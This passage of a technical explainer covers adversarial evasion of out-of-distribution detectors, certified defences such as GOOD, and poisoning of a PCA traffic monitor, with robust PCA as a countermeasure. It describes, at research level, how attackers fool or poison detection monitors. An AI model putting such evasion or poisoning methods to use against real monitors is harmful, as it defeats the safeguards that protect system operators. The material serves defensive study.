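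Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that the attacker doesn't have to guess, because changes that fool several autoencoders of the same type usually fool another one too. An attacker who knew the type of defence, but not its parameters, succeeded on 99% of MNIST digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The defence did force the attacker to use longer changes, raising the average length from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. But a length of 0.45 spread over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values is only about two grey levels per value. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) studied changes with a small total over all pixels and found that MagNet was also weak against some attackers who knew nothing about it.

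### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the difference in difficulty between detecting altered images and building a classifier that labels them correctly is smaller than it seems. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it looked easier.

A classifier that can also reject images is robust on an image $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn such a classifier into one that never rejects an image and is robust up to distance $\varepsilon/2$.

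Suppose the new classifier receives an altered image $\hat{x}$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$. It searches the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and copies that image's label. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so the label must be correct.

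The proof is the same as for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Researchers can use the result to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. A detector that works up to 8/255 implies a classifier that works up to 4/255, and researchers know a good deal about how well classifiers do at that distance. The implied classifier isn't practical, since the search would take far too long.

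Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results implied a classifier with at least 76% accuracy on photographs altered by up to 5/255, while the best comparable classifier had 30%. The comparison is rough because Hendrycks and Gimpel used Tiny-ImageNet and the classifier worked on full-sized ImageNet photographs. The detectors' claimed results were implausible mainly because most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, which were not designed to evade the detector.

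The detectors' claims could still be true if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the amount of training data seems to limit robust classifiers, not the amount of computation. Methods with mathematical guarantees also fit the argument well. On CIFAR-10, one such detector guarantees 37% accuracy for changes of up to 8/255, and a comparable classifier guarantees 39% for changes half that size.

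All of this applies to any type of detector, including one based on reconstruction error. To judge whether a PCA detector resists attack, a user needs results against attackers who know its components and threshold, because even a high AUROC against standard attacks is not enough to establish this.

*GraphRectify* (2026), which presents a detector based on a network's inner layers, notes that attackers can often bypass a detector that looks reliable against fixed attacks if they take that detector into account. Its tests include such attackers. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that adversarial changes greatly weaken detectors that use an autoencoder's reconstruction error to recognise AI-generated images.

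The defences that have held up best work on the classifier itself. Adversarial training trains the classifier on altered images, and certified methods prove that its answer stays the same for any change to an image up to a certain size. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports serious limits to both. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, scales poorly to large models, and doesn't protect against other kinds of change. Certified methods need a lot of computation, and their guarantees usually don't cover all the changes that are too small for people to see.

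## Unfamiliar images altered to pass as normal, and tampered training data

An attacker can also start with an image that the detector flags, such as one of an object absent from the classifier's training data, and alter it until the detector accepts it. A small change can move the reconstruction error only so far, which makes this attack harder, although the same limit helps attackers who alter familiar images. An attacker with access to the training images can instead tamper with the data that determine the principal components.

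### A guarantee for detectors that work on pixels

Since a change can lower the error by at most its own length, an alarm threshold of $T$ on the unsquared error gives

$$e(x+\delta) \ge e(x)-\lVert\delta\rVert > T \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert < e(x)-T.$$

In the six-eigenvalue example with three components kept, the threshold of 29 on the squared error is about 5.4 in unsquared units. An image with an unsquared error of 12 therefore stays flagged after any change shorter than 6.6, even if the attacker knows the components and the threshold. The user can compute this limit for any flagged image by subtracting the unsquared threshold from the image's unsquared error. No higher limit can be guaranteed, because a change of length 6.6 directly toward the retained subspace brings the error down to the threshold.

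With the CIFAR-10 figures from earlier (a threshold of 8.8 and changes no longer than 1.74), every image with an error above about 10.5 stays flagged. An image of uniform random noise has an error of about 16, so hiding it would take a change of about 33 grey levels per pixel value. A smooth picture of a house number probably has an error below the threshold before any change, so the detector would already accept it and the guarantee would not apply.

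The guarantee is also weaker if the detector rescales contrast first, as Moghaddam and Pentland's does, because scaling a faint patch up to length one magnifies any change to it by about the same factor.

The guarantee does not cover large changes, even if people can still recognise the picture. In the earlier example, reducing an image's contrast to 30% lowered its error from 60 to 18. This changes the image by a distance of at least 42 units, but the object in it may remain perfectly visible.

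A printed patch, such as a sticker in front of the camera, can change a few pixels by a large amount. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image. If it shifts each of its 300 colour values by half the available range, the change has a length of 8.7, which is more than the noise image's margin of about 7. There is still some protection, because the reconstruction is always the mean plus some combination of the same $k$ components. Whatever the patch shows, the error on the uncovered pixels can't be smaller than that of the best such combination for those pixels alone. If the mismatch is spread evenly over the picture and $k$ is small, a patch over a tenth of the picture removes about a tenth of the squared error, or 5% of the error itself. The noise image would still have an error of about 15. A patch helps an attacker more when it covers the unfamiliar object, or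 when the error was barely above the threshold.

Neither argument applies to an image that the attacker builds from scratch, because any combination of the retained components has zero error.

### Why the guarantee fails on network features

For a detector that works on feature vectors, the limit also depends on how far the network can stretch a change. Write $h(x)$ for the feature vector of image $x$, and $L$ for the largest stretching factor. Then

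$$|e(h(x+\delta))-e(h(x))| \le \lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert \le L\lVert\delta\rVert,$$

and the guarantee covers only changes shorter than the excess error divided by $L$. A simple upper limit for $L$ is the product of the largest stretching factors of all the layers. If each of 50 layers could double the length of a change, that product would be about $10^{15}$, and the guarantee would be worthless. The true value of $L$ is probably much smaller, but it is hard to compute for a large network.

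An attacker can succeed even if the network stretches changes to the image only modestly. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of at most 8/255 per value can be 12.2 units long. An unfamiliar photograph with a feature error 2 units above the threshold would be accepted if the network passed on only a sixth of that length, in the direction that reduces the error.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested detectors that treat an image as unfamiliar when the network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is low. They altered only the unfamiliar images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. For a network with standard training on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 84.3% to 13.0% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other categories, and from 87.7%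 to 10.6% on SVHN. An altered CIFAR-100 image therefore received higher confidence than a CIFAR-10 image about 87% of the time.

The same change has a length of at most 0.55, so it could lower a pixel detector's reconstruction error by at most 0.55. If ordinary and unfamiliar images both had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, an AUROC of 84.3% could fall only to about 79%. But a pixel detector would be unlikely to reach 84.3% on CIFAR-100 even without the change. Pixel detectors don't magnify small differences that matter for recognition, which is partly why they are hard to fool with small changes and also why they miss many new kinds of object.

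These figures are only indirect evidence about reconstruction error in features. The network computes its confidence from the same feature vector, so the attack shows that tiny pixel changes can move the vector far. Lowering the reconstruction error requires moving the vector towards the retained subspace, which may be harder than raising one logit.

Weak tests can also make a detector look robust. An attack usually searches for a harmful change by following the slope of the detector's score. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the score can be completely flat around an unfamiliar image, so the search stalls even though a harmful change exists. They used 500 search steps with five restarts, also tried changes designed for other networks, and still warned that they might have overestimated the robustness of some methods. The tests in *RODEO* (2025) included an attack with 1,000 steps and ten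 restarts. Part of a standard set of attacks could not be used there because it requires a model with at least three outputs.

### Training on altered outliers

Outlier exposure, the training on example outliers mentioned earlier, doesn't solve the problem. It raised the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images to 92.4%, but under attack the AUROC was 11.0%, slightly worse than with standard training.

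Adversarial training with outliers searches for the small change to each example outlier that makes the network most confident, then trains the network to be uncertain about the altered image. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ACET, a method of this type. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 74.5% under attack, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 90.1% for standard training. But ACET gives no guarantee, since a better search might find changes that the training missed.

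The GOOD method computes an upper bound on the network's confidence under any change of the permitted size. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values an attacker could choose, then calculates the interval of possible outputs for each layer in turn. Suppose a unit computes $2a-3b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible output is $2(0.4)-3(0.3)=-0.1$, and the largest is $2(0.6)-3(0.1)=0.9$. A ReLU unit turns this into the interval from 0 to 0.9, which the next layer takes as input. At the last layer, the intervals limit how far any logit can exceed any other, and so limit the confidence. The bound is often too high because the intervals allow combinations of extreme values that no single image could produce. Training the network to keep the bound low on example outliers reduces this problem.

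One test image is a photograph of a chimpanzee. A network trained with outlier exposure was uncertain about the original but became overconfident after a small change. For one version of GOOD, the calculation proves that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel value can raise the confidence above 22.7%, where 10% would mean complete uncertainty among the ten classes.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100. The number after GOOD is the percentage of example outliers that the worst-case limit applies to during training.

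| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, under attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, 100% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

A guaranteed AUROC of 0% means only that the calculation proves nothing about that network. The certified versions are no less accurate than networks with standard training, but they are worse than outlier exposure at detecting unaltered images. This drop in detection is largest when the limit applies to every outlier, because the outlier collection still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10's classes. A guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% or 54.2% is also of little practical use.

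Guarantees are much stronger when the unfamiliar images are clearly different. With SVHN house numbers as the ordinary data and changes of up to 0.03 per value, GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% from standard training.

These guarantees reduce accuracy so little because GOOD constrains the network only around outliers. A comparable guarantee for classification cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71.2%. With GOOD, an attacker can still alter pictures of dogs or trucks so that the network mislabels them. Tramèr's argument that detection is nearly as hard as classification concerns altered versions of familiar images, so it doesn't rule out a guarantee for unfamiliar images with little loss of accuracy.

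*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a way to avoid most of the loss in ordinary detection too. It combines a standard classifier with a separate certified network that estimates the probability $q$ that an image is familiar. If the classifier gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$ and there are $K$ classes, the combined probability is

$$q\,p_c+\frac{1-q}{K}.$$

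With ten classes, if the certified network guarantees that $q$ stays below 30%, the confidence stays below 37% whatever the classifier outputs. The classifier needs no certification, so it loses almost no accuracy.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work also covers the reverse attack, in which someone alters familiar images to set off false alarms. *HALO* (2025) presents a network trained to classify images and detect unfamiliar ones while resisting both kinds of attack. The network had the best AUROC in its comparison for both kinds and every size of change, except that a competing method called ATOM was slightly better when an attacker disguised unfamiliar images with changes of at most 1/255.

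Attacks can affect FPR95 far more than AUROC. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a strong attack lowered the proposed method's AUROC by 6.72% but doubled its FPR95. Attacking ordinary and unfamiliar images together lowered the AUROC more than attacking either group alone.

Another approach, smoothing, combines a detector's results over several noisy copies of each image. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tests one such method on CIFAR-10 with five copies of each image. The table shows the results, averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images, and the ranges cover two versions of the attack.

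| Largest change per pixel value | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 78–79% | 59–60% |
| 4/255 | 72% | 70–72% |
| 8/255 | 55–57% | 88% |

At 8/255, the detector is only slightly better than chance. The results for these three methods come from different attacks and test sets, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

Adversarial training can also weaken detection even without an attack. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared networks with many kinds of training and found almost no overall relationship between accuracy and FPR95, but among the adversarially trained networks, those with lower accuracy were clearly worse at detecting unaltered unfamiliar images. Users who give up a lot of accuracy for robustness can therefore expect to lose some ability to detect such images.

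### How a few images can move a component

All of these defences assume that the training data are sound. Turk and Pentland let their system keep learning. It could add a stranger without an operator's help once it had stored several similar pictures, and it could add new pictures of people it already recognised to the training set for the eigenfaces. They considered this an advantage because the system could follow a face as it aged and tolerate large changes that happened slowly. But continued learning also lets anyone who appears before the camera influence what the system classifies as normal.

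PCA is sensitive to such influence because variance depends on squared distances. In the six-eigenvalue example, direction 5 has a variance of 3, and a detector that keeps three components discards it. Suppose 1% of the training images lie 30 units from the mean along direction 5, half on each side, and match the mean in every other direction. The variance along direction 5 rises to about 12, which is more than the 10 along direction 3, so the detector keeps direction 5 instead of direction 3.

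Input A lies along direction 5, so its error is now zero and it passes. The threshold also rises, from 29 to about 50, because the error now includes the ordinary variation along direction 3. Input C's squared error is still 36, so it now passes too, even though nobody tampered with its direction.

Checking new images against the alarm threshold before adding them to the training set makes this much harder. If no added image has a squared error above 29, about a fifth of the training set would have to deviate along direction 5 for that direction to displace direction 3. However, the check weakens over repeated updates because added images can raise the threshold for the next round.

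*On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) examines the worst case, an adversary who can modify the entire dataset and wants to move the subspace as far as possible. It proves that the most damaging modification changes only a few entries when written in terms of the original principal components. This fits the example, in which the damage came from exchanging a retained direction for a discarded one. A clear gap between the eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff should therefore make a subspace harder to distort.

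### Poisoning a network monitor

The best-known experiments on tampering with training data, usually called poisoning, concern internet traffic. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a PCA detector for Abilene, a research network that connected 12 sites in the United States. The detector was meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It measured the traffic on 54 links every five minutes and kept four components. The attacker added traffic during the training week so that a flood in the following week would look normal.

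Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When an attacker who could observe traffic at only one point added enough traffic to raise the average load on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28%. An attacker with full knowledge of the network, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same increase in load and to more than 90% with an increase of about 30%. Rubinstein and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic and note that so much extra traffic would probably attract attention. But with an increase of 20%, the detector was close to chance even against the less informed attacker.

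The extra traffic increased the variance along the route of the planned flood, so PCA included that direction in its model of normal traffic. Some routes were vulnerable without any tampering. Nelson (2010) found in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles already lay almost entirely within the retained subspace, so a flood on that route would barely have changed the reconstruction error.

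Slow poisoning worked with less extra traffic. The detector recalculated its components every week, after removing any data it had flagged. When the attacker increased the average traffic on the target's links by 5% a week, the detector missed about half the floods after three weeks, having rejected only about 5% of the added traffic. These results come from simulated data, because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for PCA to work consistently. Changes that large would make poisoning harder to carry out precisely, but also harder to notice.

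Keeping more components doesn't help against tampered training data, according to *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). Once tampering has given a direction a large variance, a higher $k$ still retains that direction along with the others.

### Robust PCA

Robust PCA looks for directions in which most of the data vary while limiting the influence of extreme examples. The version that Rubinstein and colleagues used replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. The numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. Changing the 2 to 100 raises the standard deviation to 40 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. In the six-eigenvalue example, the 1% of extreme images would hardly affect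 this measure, so direction 5 would remain outside the subspace.

The method also replaces the mean with a type of median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. It then searches for the direction with the greatest median absolute deviation, removes the variation along that direction, and repeats until it has $k$ components. Unlike PCA, it has no exact formula for the best directions, so it approximates them by trying many angles.

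The alarm threshold also has to be set carefully. Rubinstein and colleagues found that large errors were more common than they would be under a normal distribution, and that Jackson and Mudholkar's formula set the threshold far too low for the robust components. They instead fitted a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimated its centre and spread with medians.

On clean data, the resulting detector performed about as well as ordinary PCA. Nelson reports that when poisoning raised the traffic by 10%, the detector's balance of detections and false alarms worsened only slightly, while that of ordinary PCA deteriorated badly. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the same work, adds that the robust detector had far fewer false alarms under poisoning.

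In theory, an attacker must control half the data to move the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far. Less tampering can still move it somewhat, and this limit offers little protection if poisoned images gradually become the majority. Robust PCA may also mistake rare but legitimate variation for tampering. If 5% of a family's pictures were taken with the lights off, ordinary PCA might devote a component to them, but robust PCA might leave them outside the subspace and flag them. Robust PCA's search would also take much longer for thousands of pixels than for 54 links, so an image system would probably have to compress its pictures first.

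A simpler precaution is to keep a fixed set of trusted images and recompute their errors after every update. In the six-eigenvalue example, replacing direction 3 with direction 5 raises the average squared error of ordinary images from 10 to 17. If the user reapplies a 90% variance threshold, the detector keeps both directions and the average instead falls to 7. An unexplained rise or fall is a reason to inspect the new data. The errors should be compared with those from the original components, because slow poisoning may change them very little from one update to the next.
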